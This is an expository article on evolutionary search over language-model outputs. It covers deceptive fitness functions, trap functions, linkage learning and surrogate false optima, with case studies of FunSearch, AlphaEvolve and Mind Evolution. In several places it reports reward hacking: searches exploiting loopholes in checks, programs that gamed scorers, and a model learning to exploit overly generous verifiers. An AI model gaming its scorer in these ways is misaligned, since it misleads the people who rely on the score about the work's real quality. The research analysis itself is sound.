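# What evolutionary computation teaches about searching model outputs with imperfect verifiers

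## Populations, scores and search over model outputs

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which a program keeps a set of candidate solutions to a problem (the population), gives each one a score for quality (its fitness), and makes new candidates by altering and mixing the better ones. Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* traces the idea to the 1950s. In the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel and John Holland in the United States and Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany built separate versions, which became a single field only in the early 1990s.

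Researchers now run the same kind of search over the outputs of large language models. The model writes many answers or programs, a scoring procedure rates them, and a controlling program keeps the best or sends them back to the model for rewriting. The search happens at inference time, after training, with the model's weights fixed.

The true objective of such a search is the quantity its designer wants to maximise, such as a program's speed or the share of correct answers, whether or not anyone can measure it while the search runs. The proxy score is the number the search actually maximises. The two are the same for some problems but differ for many.

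### One generation

Suppose the task is to find a short delivery route through fifty towns. The program starts with 100 random routes and then repeats four steps:

1. Score: compute the length of every route. Shorter is fitter.
2. Select: pick parents, with better odds for the fitter routes.
3. Vary: splice two parents into a child (crossover), or make a small random change to one, such as swapping two towns (mutation).
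4. Replace: score the children and decide who stays. If parents and children compete for the same 100 places, the best route so far can never drop out. If the children simply take over, it can.

Most of the design choices are in the selection step. Eiben and Schoenauer describe tournament selection as the most widely used method. It draws T candidates at random and takes the best of them as a parent. T sets the selection pressure, which is how strongly the search favours its top scorers. In a population of 100, the best route wins every tournament it enters, so it wins 2% of tournaments of two and 10% of tournaments of ten. The change is much larger for routes in the worse half, which win about a quarter of tournaments of two but fewer than one in a thousand tournaments of ten. High pressure speeds up progress but also uses up the population's variety, sometimes before the search has found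 anything good, which is called premature convergence.

The search can be pictured as climbing a fitness landscape, which consists of the possible candidates, the moves that turn one into another, and the score of each as its height. Eiben and Schoenauer point out that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains. Anything the designer left out of the score plays no part in selection.

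### The same loop with a language model

The language-model version uses the same four steps. A candidate is a piece of text or a program. In the variation step, the model is prompted with one or more earlier attempts and their scores, and instructed to write a better one. Fitness comes from a verifier, which is any procedure that scores candidates or accepts and rejects them.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one iteration of its system in a few lines of pseudocode. The controller draws a parent program from a database, along with some other past programs as inspiration. It builds a prompt from them, asks the model for an edit, applies the edit to the parent to make a child program, runs the evaluator on the child, and stores the child with its scores.

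*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, complete example. The goal is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden block, meaning three rows and three columns that cross only in ones. The candidates are programs that each output two grids. The first grid scores its number of ones, doubled if it ties the record so far and quadrupled if it beats it, but scores −1 if it contains a forbidden block. The second grid may contain forbidden blocks, and scores up to half a point for having fewer than expected from its density of ones. After three or more phases of 100 iterations, at under $30 per grid size, the search settled three open values, including 116 ones for an 11 by 21 grid. Even in this clean case, the proxy score isn't quite the true objective, because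 the bonuses and the second grid serve only to guide the search. The difference does no harm, because anyone can count the ones in the final grid and check it for forbidden blocks.

Mutation by a language model also differs in kind from swapping two towns at random. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) stress that the model's edits respect the code's syntax and draw on the parents' logic and any advice in the user's prompt. So a far larger share of the children should be worth scoring, but each one requires a model call.

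### How often a search selects

Methods that search over model outputs differ most in how many times they act on the score.

Best-of-N acts on it once. Draw N independent samples from the model, score them all, return the highest. No sample influences any other.

Beam search uses scores to select partial answers at every step. For example, the model writes the first line of several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a verifier scores them. The program keeps a fixed number of the best, extends each in several ways, and scores again. Selection is deterministic, and the program permanently discards any partial solution that falls below the cutoff, even narrowly.

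Particle filtering also selects after every step, but it does so at random. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025), the program holds N partial answers, called particles. It extends each by one step, scores them, and draws N survivors with replacement, with chances proportional to the exponential of the score. A partial answer that scores 0.9 is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.5, whereas beam search with room for only one of them would always keep the 0.9. The argument for drawing at random is that the scores are estimates, and the single highest-scoring answer is more sensitive to errors in them than the broad mass of well-scoring answers is. On mathematics problems with small models, Puri and colleagues report that accuracy improved with compute 4 to 16 times faster than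 under deterministic search. This result fits the argument, though it comes from one domain.

Evolutionary search works on whole candidates, selects once per generation, and builds the next generation from the candidates it selected. It can repeat selection for as long as the search budget allows, whereas the length of an answer limits the number of selections in beam search and particle filtering. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts three ways to search the outputs of image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Best-of-N selects among finished pictures, while particle methods select among unfinished ones but remain limited to the pool they started with. The paper's evolutionary method mutates the noise and the unfinished pictures, so it reaches pictures that were never in the pool.

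Whether the extra rounds pay for themselves is less clear than the headline results suggest. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs of program search on five tasks. One evolutionary proposal consumed about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, because its prompt carries earlier programs along. With equal tokens on both sides, and with programs that gamed the scorer removed, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of task and method. The other three pairings showed a lead of 23 to 28%, and all three concerned one geometry problem where editing a good program keeps paying off. (The comparison somewhat favours sampling, since the evolutionary runs were still improving where it stops.)

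### What produces the score

Exact checkers are at one end of the range of verifiers. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Counting the ones in a legal grid is also exact. A candidate that passes an exact checker has the property being tested, no matter how extensive the search that produced it. The designer may still have specified the wrong property.

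Unit tests are incomplete checkers. Each one compares a program's output on a particular input with the expected result, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. They are still convenient fitness functions. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends scoring a program by the share of tests it passes rather than by pass or fail, because partial credit lets the search favor programs that pass more tests even before any program passes them all.

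No such code exists for most of what people ask of language models, such as a clear explanation, a sound argument or a kind reply. The score has to come from a learned verifier, which is a trained model that scores or accepts candidates. A reward model is a learned verifier that returns a graded score. There are two common ways to train one.

To collect preferences, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer a beats answer b at 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices. If a scores 2 points higher than b, it wins 88% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Skywork Reward, a model trained this way on curated pairs. Only differences between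 scores enter the formula, so a high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives the raters saw, not that it is correct.

Training data with correctness labels consist of solutions to problems with known answers, with each solution marked right or wrong. These data suit an outcome reward model, which evaluates a finished answer as a whole. In *ScalePRM* (2025), such a model takes as input the problem, the solution and a question about whether the answer is correct, and outputs yes or no.

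A process reward model judges every step of the reasoning, so it can guide beam search and particle filtering, which need scores for unfinished answers. However, someone has to label the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to PRM800K, a large public set of step-level labels for mathematics. Labelling by hand is slow, and V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, describe the usual shortcut, which is to stop a solution after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. The label then measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that step, so an invalid step counts as correct if the model recovers from it.

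The search also needs one number per candidate, so the designer has to combine the step scores. For a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.36, taking the lowest gives 0.5, and taking the last gives 0.9. Puri and colleagues compared these rules and also tried having the model give the whole partial answer a single score, which worked surprisingly well in their tests.

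None of this makes a learned verifier exact. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that process reward models are trained models, not ground truth, and can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to reward hacking, in which the search selects candidates that score high without serving the true objective.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Mind Evolution

Most current systems descend from FunSearch. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three on a line. The user wrote a fixed program that adds points greedily, and the search evolved only the small function that determines which point to try next. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of that function, sorted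 by score, and the model wrote the next one. To maintain variety, the system divided the population into separate islands, and periodically wiped the worse half of the islands and reseeded them from the survivors. The user's "evaluate" function, which was ordinary code, did the scoring by running the program and returning the size of the set. After about a million samples, the search had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

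AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, evolves whole files of code and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. A user-written function again scores each candidate, here with one or more numbers. The system can test candidates in stages, easiest tests first, so that it spends little compute on weak programs. Novikov and colleagues used it to find a way of multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method needs. They rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers before scoring, so that a small numerical error could not make an incorrect solution look correct. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model as a learned verifier, in a separate call, to grade qualities that code can't easily capture, such as a program's simplicity, and add those grades to the scores.

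Georgiev and colleagues later ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in a mode where each candidate is a search program with a fixed time budget, scored by the best object it finds. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second system called Deep Think then derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical, and they also saw runs that exploited loopholes in the checks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the tool has more recently been used in chip design, to cut surplus writes in the company's Spanner database by 20%, and to cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

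Mind Evolution, the method in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), applies the loop to travel plans and meeting schedules written in ordinary language. The model lists the faults of the parent plans as a critic, then writes the revision as an author. With four islands, five conversations per island, four turns each and ten generations, a run produces at most 800 plans. A hand-written program parses each plan, counts the broken constraints, and returns a score and a written list of the problems. On a travel-planning benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a 2024 model) solved 5.6% of cases in one attempt, 55.6% with best-of-N and up to 800 samples, and 95.6% with Mind Evolution. Lee and colleagues describe reward models and other learned judges as noisy and not perfectly reliable, and leave them for future work.

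### The central question

The best-known results of this kind use scoring functions that can be written as code. When a reward model replaces that code, a candidate's score S is its true value U plus an error E, and selection favours a high S whether it comes from U or E. As the search raises S, does U also rise, level off, or fall?

Whether a verifier errs on the generous or the strict side seems to matter a good deal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments that trained a small model against several imperfect scoring signals, on a task where an exact checker could show how each one erred. The model learned to exploit verifiers that were too generous, whereas those that were too strict only weakened the training signal. This result comes from training on one narrow family of tasks, and search at inference time does not change the model's weights. But the search still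 selects on S, so a generous error can move a bad candidate to the top.

A search can also fail when E is zero everywhere, meaning the score is right about every candidate, because a series of small improvements in score can lead away from the best one. This failure can look like one caused by a wrong score, since in both cases the search stops at a candidate that its designer did not want. More variety and a longer search help the population get off a minor peak if the score is correct, but if the score is wrong, they give the search more chances to find the candidates where it is most wrong.

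## Deceptive functions: when a correct score points the wrong way

Researchers in the 1980s worked out how a correct score can mislead a search. They studied genetic algorithms, the kind of evolutionary search that applies crossover and mutation to strings of ones and zeros. These strings are very different from essays or programs, but when they are short, anyone can list every candidate and work out exactly why a search goes wrong.

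### Schemata and building blocks

A schema (plural schemata) is a pattern with some positions fixed and the rest free. With `*` for a free position, `**0*11` covers every six-bit string that has 0 in third place and 1 in the last two, including 100111 and 010011. The number of fixed positions is the schema's order, here three. Every six-bit string fits 64 schemata, because each position can be free or fixed at the string's own value. Scoring one string therefore gives a little information about all 64.

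*What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) reviews the theory John Holland built on this idea. The fitness of a schema is the average score of the strings that fit it. Selection copies high-scoring strings, so schemata with above-average fitness spread. Under Holland's schema theorem, the schemata that have done best so far receive exponentially more trials over time. Low-order schemata, which fix only a few positions, settle first because the population contains more examples of them. Among 100 random strings, about 50 have a 1 in any given position, but only about 6 have a 1 in all of four given positions. Crossover then splices strings with different good patterns, and some children inherit both. According to the building-block hypothesis, genetic algorithms succeed because short good patterns combine in this way into longer good ones.

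The process finds the best string only if the parts that score well on average also appear in that string. Many problems have this property, at least roughly. For example, a short delivery route usually contains short routes through each neighbourhood.

### The minimal deceptive problem

In a 1980 dissertation, Bethke constructed functions that lack the property, and David Goldberg later named them deceptive. Goldberg's minimal deceptive problem (1987) is the smallest example. It has two bits, and 11 has the highest score, but strings that start with 0 score better on average than strings that start with 1. For example, if the scores are 3 for 00, 2 for 01, 0 for 10 and 4 for 11, strings that start with 0 average 2.5 and strings that start with 1 average 2. Strings that end with 1 average 3, and strings that end with 0 average 1.5. The second position must favour 1 in this way, because if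 0 had the higher average in both positions, adding the two inequalities would give 00 a higher score than 11.

Even in the smallest case, a misleading average does not always make a search fail. A search that flips one bit at a time and keeps only improvements gets stuck at 00, because both of its neighbours score lower. Swapping the scores of 00 and 01 leaves the averages for the first position unchanged, but the same search then goes from 00 to 01 to 11. Goldberg distinguished these two versions.

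A genetic algorithm usually solves the harder version too. If the population starts with equal numbers of the four strings and parents are chosen in proportion to their scores, without crossover, the share of 11 grows from 25% to 44% after one round of selection and to 55% after two. This happens because selection acts on whole strings, and a quarter of the population is the right answer from the start. The algorithm has serious trouble only with longer strings, in which the best combination is rare.

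### The four-bit trap

*Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms* (Liepins and Vose, 1991) defines a function as fully deceptive if, whenever some but not all positions are fixed, the pattern with the highest average differs from the optimum in every fixed position. The search therefore heads for the string that differs from the optimum in every position, which *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) calls the deceptive attractor.

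The standard example of a deceptive function is the trap function, which David Ackley introduced in 1987 and Deb and Goldberg analysed in 1991. It scores a string of bits only by its number of ones. Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry give a formula for a block of k bits with u ones in *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*. The score is 1 if u = k, and (1 − δ)(1 − u/(k − 1)) otherwise, where δ is the difference between the scores of the all-ones and all-zeros strings. With k = 4, δ = 0.25 and scores multiplied by 4, the string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones. So 0000 scores 3, and a string with three ones scores 0.

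| Positions fixed | Average score, all fixed at 0 | Average score, all fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Two | 2 | 1.25 |
| Three | 2.5 | 2 |
| All four | 3 | 4 |

Ones score higher than zeros only in the last row. A search that builds its answer from patterns of three bits or fewer will assemble 0000, even though every score it used was correct.

Steepest ascent, which tries every one-bit flip and takes the best, usually fails on this function. It finds 1111 only if it starts there or at one of the four strings with three ones, which makes 5 of the 16 possible starts. Ten such blocks side by side, with their scores added, make a 40-bit problem. To solve it, the search has to start from one of those 5 strings in every block, and a random start does so with probability (5/16)^10, or about 9 in a million. For a search that takes the first improvement it finds, the chance of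 success is about 1 in a billion, because all four flips from a string such as 1110 raise the score and only one of them leads to 1111.

### Does deception explain difficulty?

Das and Whitley (1991) state the strongest view in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. The case for it rests on a simple method, which draws random strings, compares the average score with 0 and with 1 in each position, and sets each position to the value with the better average. This is enough, without any evolution, to solve problems in which no single position is misleading, so the problems that remain hard must be deceptive.

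Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected to the use of these averages because they give every string equal weight. Strings are equally common in a population only at the start of a run, if ever, and after selection most of the population is high scorers. Suppose a population for one block of the four-bit trap contains all 16 strings in equal numbers. One round of selection in proportion to score triples the share of 1111. Strings with a 1 in first place then average 2.56, against 2 for strings with a 0, which reverses the misleading average. With ten blocks and one total score, however, the other nine blocks dilute the effect. After the same round of selection, the averages within a block still favour 0, by 1.56 to 1.25. Grefenstette was right that the averages leave out the effect of selection, but that effect helps the search much less when many blocks share a score.

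Forrest and Mitchell examined the claim using problems that are hard without being fully deceptive. Reiko Tanese had built test functions by adding up 32 terms. In the version that Forrest and Mitchell re-ran, each term depends on eight positions of a 32-bit string and adds or subtracts its weight according to whether the number of ones there is odd or even. The best string collects all 32 weights. Any schema with fewer than eight fixed positions averages exactly zero, so the low-order averages neither guide the search nor mislead it. In 20 runs, a genetic algorithm with 256 strings never found the optimum and averaged 88% of its score, while repeated hill climbing from random starts reached 95%.

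The main cause was overlap between the terms. With 32 terms of eight positions each, every position in a 32-bit string belongs to eight terms on average, so a flip that satisfies one term tends to break others. The population quickly got stuck on one set of satisfied terms. When Forrest and Mitchell spread the same number of terms over 128 positions, the genetic algorithm found the optimum in 19 of 20 runs. They also proved that functions of this type can't be fully deceptive, though whether they contain milder deception depends on how one defines it.

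The Royal Road functions are a cleaner counterexample. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks and gives points for each block of all ones. Completed pairs of blocks and completed halves earn extra points, and a string of 64 ones scores 256. No average is misleading here, but a 1 in a given position raises the average score by only about 0.06, because the other seven bits of its block are all ones in just 1 string out of 128. The sampling method described above would need thousands of strings to detect such a small difference. Mitchell and colleagues note that changing the points or removing levels can make such functions arbitrarily difficult.

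A search can also succeed on a deceptive problem. Louis and Rawlins, in *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, describe a class of partly deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms with crossover and hard for hill climbers. A search that misses the optimum may still do well enough. On the ten-block trap, a string of 40 zeros scores 30 out of 40. Forrest and Mitchell point out that in several supposedly deceptive problems the two peaks are so close in height that, for many applications, it would not matter which one the search found.

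A function that isn't deceptive can still be hard for some searches, as a small change to the trap shows. If the score of 1111 is raised from 4 to 8 and the other scores stay the same, every average in the table favours ones (1.625 against 1.5 for a single position), so the function is no longer deceptive at any order. The change helps only searches that respond to the averages. Steepest ascent still succeeds from the same 5 of the 16 starts, and its chance of solving ten blocks is still 9 in a million.

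The choice of representation matters as much. Liepins and Vose recoded a fully deceptive function, very similar to the trap, so that every average favours the optimum. Applied to the four-bit trap, their recoding changes 1111 to 0001 and leaves 0000 as it is, which puts the two peaks one flip apart. Steepest ascent then succeeds from 11 of the 16 starts and solves ten blocks about 2% of the time. The recoding changes which candidates are neighbours but leaves their scores the same. However, Forrest and Mitchell observe that finding a suitable recoding is usually intractable in practice.

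Das and Whitley's claim is therefore too strong. Deception is one of several causes of difficulty, and the same scores can be deceptive or harmless depending on which moves the search uses.

### Fitness-distance correlation

*Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, by Jones and Forrest, proposes a more direct measure, the correlation between candidates' scores and their distances from the optimum. For strings, the distance is the number of positions where the two differ. The correlation is the covariance of the scores and distances divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is near −1 when scores rise steadily as candidates get closer to the optimum.

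*Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (Beaudoin, Verel et al., 2006) gives the thresholds that Terry Jones set by experiment for fitness distance correlation. A value of −0.15 or below marks an easy problem, and 0.15 or above a deceptive one. Values in between are of little use for predicting difficulty. Jones and Forrest report that the measure correctly classifies some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as hard, and that it is consistent with the surprising results on the Tanese and Royal Road functions.

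The four-bit trap has a correlation of +0.34, well into the deceptive range. Without the optimum, 1111, the correlation over the other 15 strings is exactly +1, because every step away from the optimum adds one point to the score.

However, the calculation requires knowing the optimum, which is what the search is supposed to find. Someone who believed 0000 was the best string would measure distances from there, get −0.34, and conclude the problem was easy. The correlation also doesn't reflect problem size. Jones proved that joining copies of a problem leaves the correlation unchanged, so one trap block and ten both score +0.34, although steepest ascent solves one block 31% of the time and ten almost never.

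Researchers have also published counterexamples in which the measure gives the wrong answer. Beaudoin and colleagues found that it weakens on landscapes where many neighbouring candidates have equal scores. They built such 16-bit landscapes from a deceptive trap function and an easy one. As the number of equal neighbours grew, the correlation shrank towards zero for both. Once candidates had more than about seven equal neighbours on average, a genetic algorithm solved either kind in roughly 70% of runs. A plot of the scores against the distances predicted this result, but the correlation did not.

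### Linkage learning

Novelty search rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones, but problems like the ten-block trap can be solved more directly. The trap misleads a search that changes bits separately, but a search that changes all four bits of a block together can reach the best setting without passing through lower scores. The deception is bounded, meaning that it exists only within small groups of positions. If the designer knows the groups, trying all 16 settings of each block solves the problem in 160 evaluations, even though there are about a trillion possible strings. *Gray Box Optimization for Mk Landscapes (NK Landscapes and MAX-kSAT)* proves that an optimiser with access to the separate parts of the score can solve such problems efficiently.

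Usually nobody knows the groups in advance, so linkage learning infers them from the population while the search runs. Ondas and colleagues tested two ways of evolving programs without it, ordinary crossover and sampling each part of a program independently. The number of evaluations grew as a low-order polynomial in the problem's size when every part contributed separately, but appeared to grow exponentially for both methods on a version built from traps.

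The Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm, which Dirk Thierens devised, is one of the best-known remedies. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm*, describe how it works:

1. Select a set of strings from the population. For each pair of positions, measure how well the value in one predicts the value in the other.
2. Join the two most closely related positions into a cluster, then the next closest pair of clusters, and so on until one cluster contains everything. Counting single positions, a 40-bit string gives 79 clusters.
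3. Go through the clusters one at a time, swapping the bits in each between two parents. If either child beats both parents, the children take the parents' places. Otherwise, the parents stay.

On the trap, selection tends to fill the blocks with 0000 and 1111. Bits in the same block then agree, while bits in different blocks agree only by chance, so the clusters match the blocks. Swapping a whole block can turn 0000 into 1111 and gain a point, whereas swapping one bit would lose a point. A crossover that takes each bit at random from either parent would produce 1111 from 0000 and 1111 only once in 16 tries on average. Swapping needs a 1111 to copy, and in a population of 100 random strings there is a 98% chance that every one of the ten blocks is 1111 in at least one string.

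All this helps only if the highest score is correct. Suppose the verifier is wrong about 1111, which gets its 4 points but has a true value of 0, and right about everything else. Steepest ascent still ends at 0000 in 11 blocks out of 16, so over ten blocks it reaches a true value of about 21 out of a possible 30. It does well because the slope leads it away from 1111, which was the best answer in the first case and is now the worst. A linkage-learning search that works as intended is the better optimiser, so it finds 1111 in all ten blocks and ends with a true value of 0. The scores are identical in the two cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish them.

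### When the moves are rewrites by a language model

The recoding shows that whether a score is deceptive depends on which candidates are one move apart. This also applies to essays and programs, although schemata do not carry over directly because essays and programs have no fixed positions. For a language model, a move is a rewrite. Some rewrites are far more likely than others, and their probabilities depend on the model, the instructions and any earlier attempts in the prompt.

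Suppose the task is to write a program that pays any amount with as few coins as possible. The coins are worth 1, 3 and 4, and the tests are the amounts from 1 to 20. A greedy program, which always takes the largest coin that fits, passes 16 of the 20 tests. It fails on 6, for example, because it pays 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. A correct program can work upwards from small amounts and store the best answer for each, but half of such a program may pass no tests. A search that edits one line at a time can therefore get stuck on the greedy program. A model avoids the low-scoring intermediate programs if it replaces the greedy program with the complete correct one in a single rewrite.

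One could define deception for such a search by comparing each candidate's score with the chance of reaching the best candidate from it in, say, ten rewrites. The score is deceptive wherever higher-scoring candidates have a lower chance. This is fitness-distance correlation with distance replaced by the chance of reaching the best candidate through the model's own rewrites, and it still requires knowing which candidate is best.

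The existing measurements mostly concern ruggedness, which is how abruptly scores change between similar candidates. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) reports landscapes with many local peaks of similar height, and large differences between tasks and between models. A rugged landscape can trap a search without being deceptive, since its peaks need not lie in any particular direction. *SAGE* (2026), which searches for better prompts, estimates how quickly the similarity of scores fades as prompts become less alike in meaning. This method could not have detected deception, because its formula for the correlation, e^(−d/a) at distance d, is never negative, and because it uses only prompts good enough to enter the pool of top scorers, which leaves out most of the valleys.

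There is some evidence that language models can search difficult landscapes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), models proposed new protein sequences on an artificial landscape where the effect of one change depends strongly on others. They beat a simple evolutionary algorithm by 60 to 104%. But each mutation in that algorithm changed at most one amino acid, while the models could change several at once. Their advantage may come from making larger changes as much as from any knowledge of proteins. A search that changed four bits at once would also escape the four-bit trap.

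Language models' tendency to repeat program structures is a separate problem. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result without scoring it. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a random new part, showed no comparable convergence. A search that relies on language models for mutation can therefore keep returning to the same few structures even when the score leads directly toward the best program.

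The theory has a similar gap. *Position* (2025), which argues for mathematical analysis of systems built from language models, analyzes evolutionary search on a function that counts correct blocks of text. Each correct block adds a point regardless of what the others contain, so the function is not deceptive.

None of these studies measures how often a model's rewrites reach a known best answer when the score leads away from it. An experiment modeled on the coin problem could start many searches from the greedy program, count how often each model reaches a correct one, and repeat the searches with tests that give the greedy program less credit. If the success rate rises as the credit falls, the score was deceptive for that model. If the rate stays the same, the obstacle is probably the rewrites. The experiment would need a problem that the model has not already learned to solve, which rules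 out coin change itself for any current model.

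## False optima: when the score is a learned approximation

In the last variant of the trap, one wrong score, the one for 1111, made the better optimiser return the worse answer. Engineers routinely work with scores that are at least slightly wrong everywhere. Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* reports that a single three-dimensional airflow simulation can take over ten hours, and an evolutionary search may need thousands of scores. So engineers run the true evaluation on a limited number of designs, fit a faster model, called a surrogate, to the results, and let the search use the surrogate's predictions. A reward model does much the same job, replacing human judgement that is too slow and costly to collect for every answer.

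### Noise, robustness, approximation and change

*Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) divides the uncertainties in evolutionary search into four kinds. The table gives the formula for each, where U(x) is the true value of a candidate x.

| Kind | What the search should or does maximise | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The average of U(x) + z over random z | Each evaluation adds a fresh random error z, for example from a sensor |
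| Robustness | The average of U(x + δ) over random δ | The candidate itself changes by δ after the search, for example in manufacturing |
| Approximation | U(x) if the true function scores x, U(x) + E(x) if a surrogate does | The surrogate has an error E(x) at x |
| Change over time | U_t(x) | The true function depends on the time t, for example because new jobs reach a factory |

Robustness is unusual because an exactly correct score can still rank the wrong candidate first. Suppose one blade design scores 10 when cut exactly but 0 when the machine cuts slightly too much or too little, while another scores 6 in all three cases. If the cases are equally likely, the first design averages 3.3 and the second 6.

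Noise and approximation both add an error to the true value. Noise varies between evaluations and usually averages to zero, so taking the mean of N evaluations reduces the error by a factor of √N. A surrogate's error depends only on the candidate. Jin and Branke point out that this error is fixed once the surrogate exists and does not average to zero, so scoring the same candidate again does not reduce it.

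For example, suppose candidate A has a true value of 0.7 and candidate B has 0.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, B scores higher 36% of the time when each is evaluated once. When each is evaluated 100 times, B's average is higher about once in 5,000 tries. A surrogate that scores A correctly but overrates B by 0.2 gives A 0.7 and B 0.8, and repeating the evaluation doesn't change those scores.

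Noise and surrogate error also behave differently over many generations. A candidate that survives because of a lucky noisy score loses that advantage when the search scores it again, and the noise in its children's scores is independent. Surrogates are usually smooth, so when they overrate a candidate, they tend to overrate its neighbours too. The children then inherit the error, and selection can favour larger and larger errors as if they were real improvements.

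A typical reward model has the fixed kind of error, since it always returns the same number for the same prompt and answer. A language model that writes out an assessment before giving a grade has both kinds. Averaging its grades over many runs removes the variation between them, but not a consistent bias such as overrating long answers.

### A search that trusted a neural network

A false optimum is an optimum of the surrogate that is not an optimum of the true objective. Jin illustrates it with a curve fitted through a few samples, which has a minimum between two of them where the true curve has none. Jin considers it very likely that a search that uses a surrogate to score candidates will converge to a false optimum.

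That warning draws on work that began with a conference paper, *On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions* (Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff, 2000). In a longer study on two standard test functions, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that the search converges incorrectly when the surrogate has false optima. A patent application, *Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), describes such experiments in detail.

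The search used an evolution strategy, in which each candidate is a list of real numbers and mutation adds a random amount to each number. The strategy adjusts the typical size of these changes as it runs. In the larger tests, 3 parents produced 12 children per generation, and the best 3 children replaced the parents. Lower scores are better on both test functions.

One was the Ackley function, a wide funnel covered in small regular dips. For two variables its standard formula is

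f(x₁, x₂) = 20 + e − 20·exp(−0.2·√((x₁² + x₂²)/2)) − exp((cos 2πx₁ + cos 2πx₂)/2),

with a minimum of 0 at the origin. Jin and Sendhoff trained a network with 20 hidden nodes on 600 points, all from one earlier run of evolution on the true function. They chose this source to imitate an engineer who has only the records of past attempts. Such points are unevenly spread, because a search spends most of its time in the areas it has come to favour. The trained network had a false minimum near (1, −4), where the true function is about 8.8. When the evolution strategy used the network as its score, it converged there.

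The other was the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley with a nearly flat floor. The network learned from 150 points, again from a single run. Its approximation made one arm of the valley almost flat and had its lowest point where the true value is very large, so a search that relies on the approximation ends up there.

Jin and Sendhoff then added 150 random points to the training data for each function. The false minima disappeared, and evolution on the retrained networks found near-optimal points. With 12 variables, they added 450 random points to the existing 1,000, and the networks fitted their training data well, but the search still converged incorrectly on both functions.

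The number of variables explains much of the difference. Halving the range of every variable divides a two-variable space into 4 regions and a twelve-variable space into 4,096. Even if each of the 1,450 points fell in a different region, 2,646 of the 4,096 regions would contain no data. Covering twelve variables as densely as 150 points cover two would take 150⁶ points, or about 11 trillion.

A good fit to the available data is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is safe to search. The fit was to training data, and a test on new random points would have been stricter, but a search doesn't visit points at random. A surrogate could be exact on 9,999 candidates out of 10,000 and greatly overrate the last one. Its average error would be tiny, yet a search that scored all 10,000 could still return the one bad candidate. Conversely, a surrogate that adds 5 to every score has a large average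 error but always picks the right winner. *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin and Rasheed, 2005) accordingly lists a measure of whether the surrogate selects the same candidates as the true function.

Some approximation errors are useful. A smooth surrogate can level out the minor peaks of a rugged function, making it easier to climb. But Jin adds that it is generally hard to build one that keeps the best point in the same place. The four-bit trap shows how smoothing can fail. The best straight-line fit of its 16 scores to the number of ones falls by 0.375 with each additional one, so the fit's only peak is 0000, even though the true optimum is 1111.

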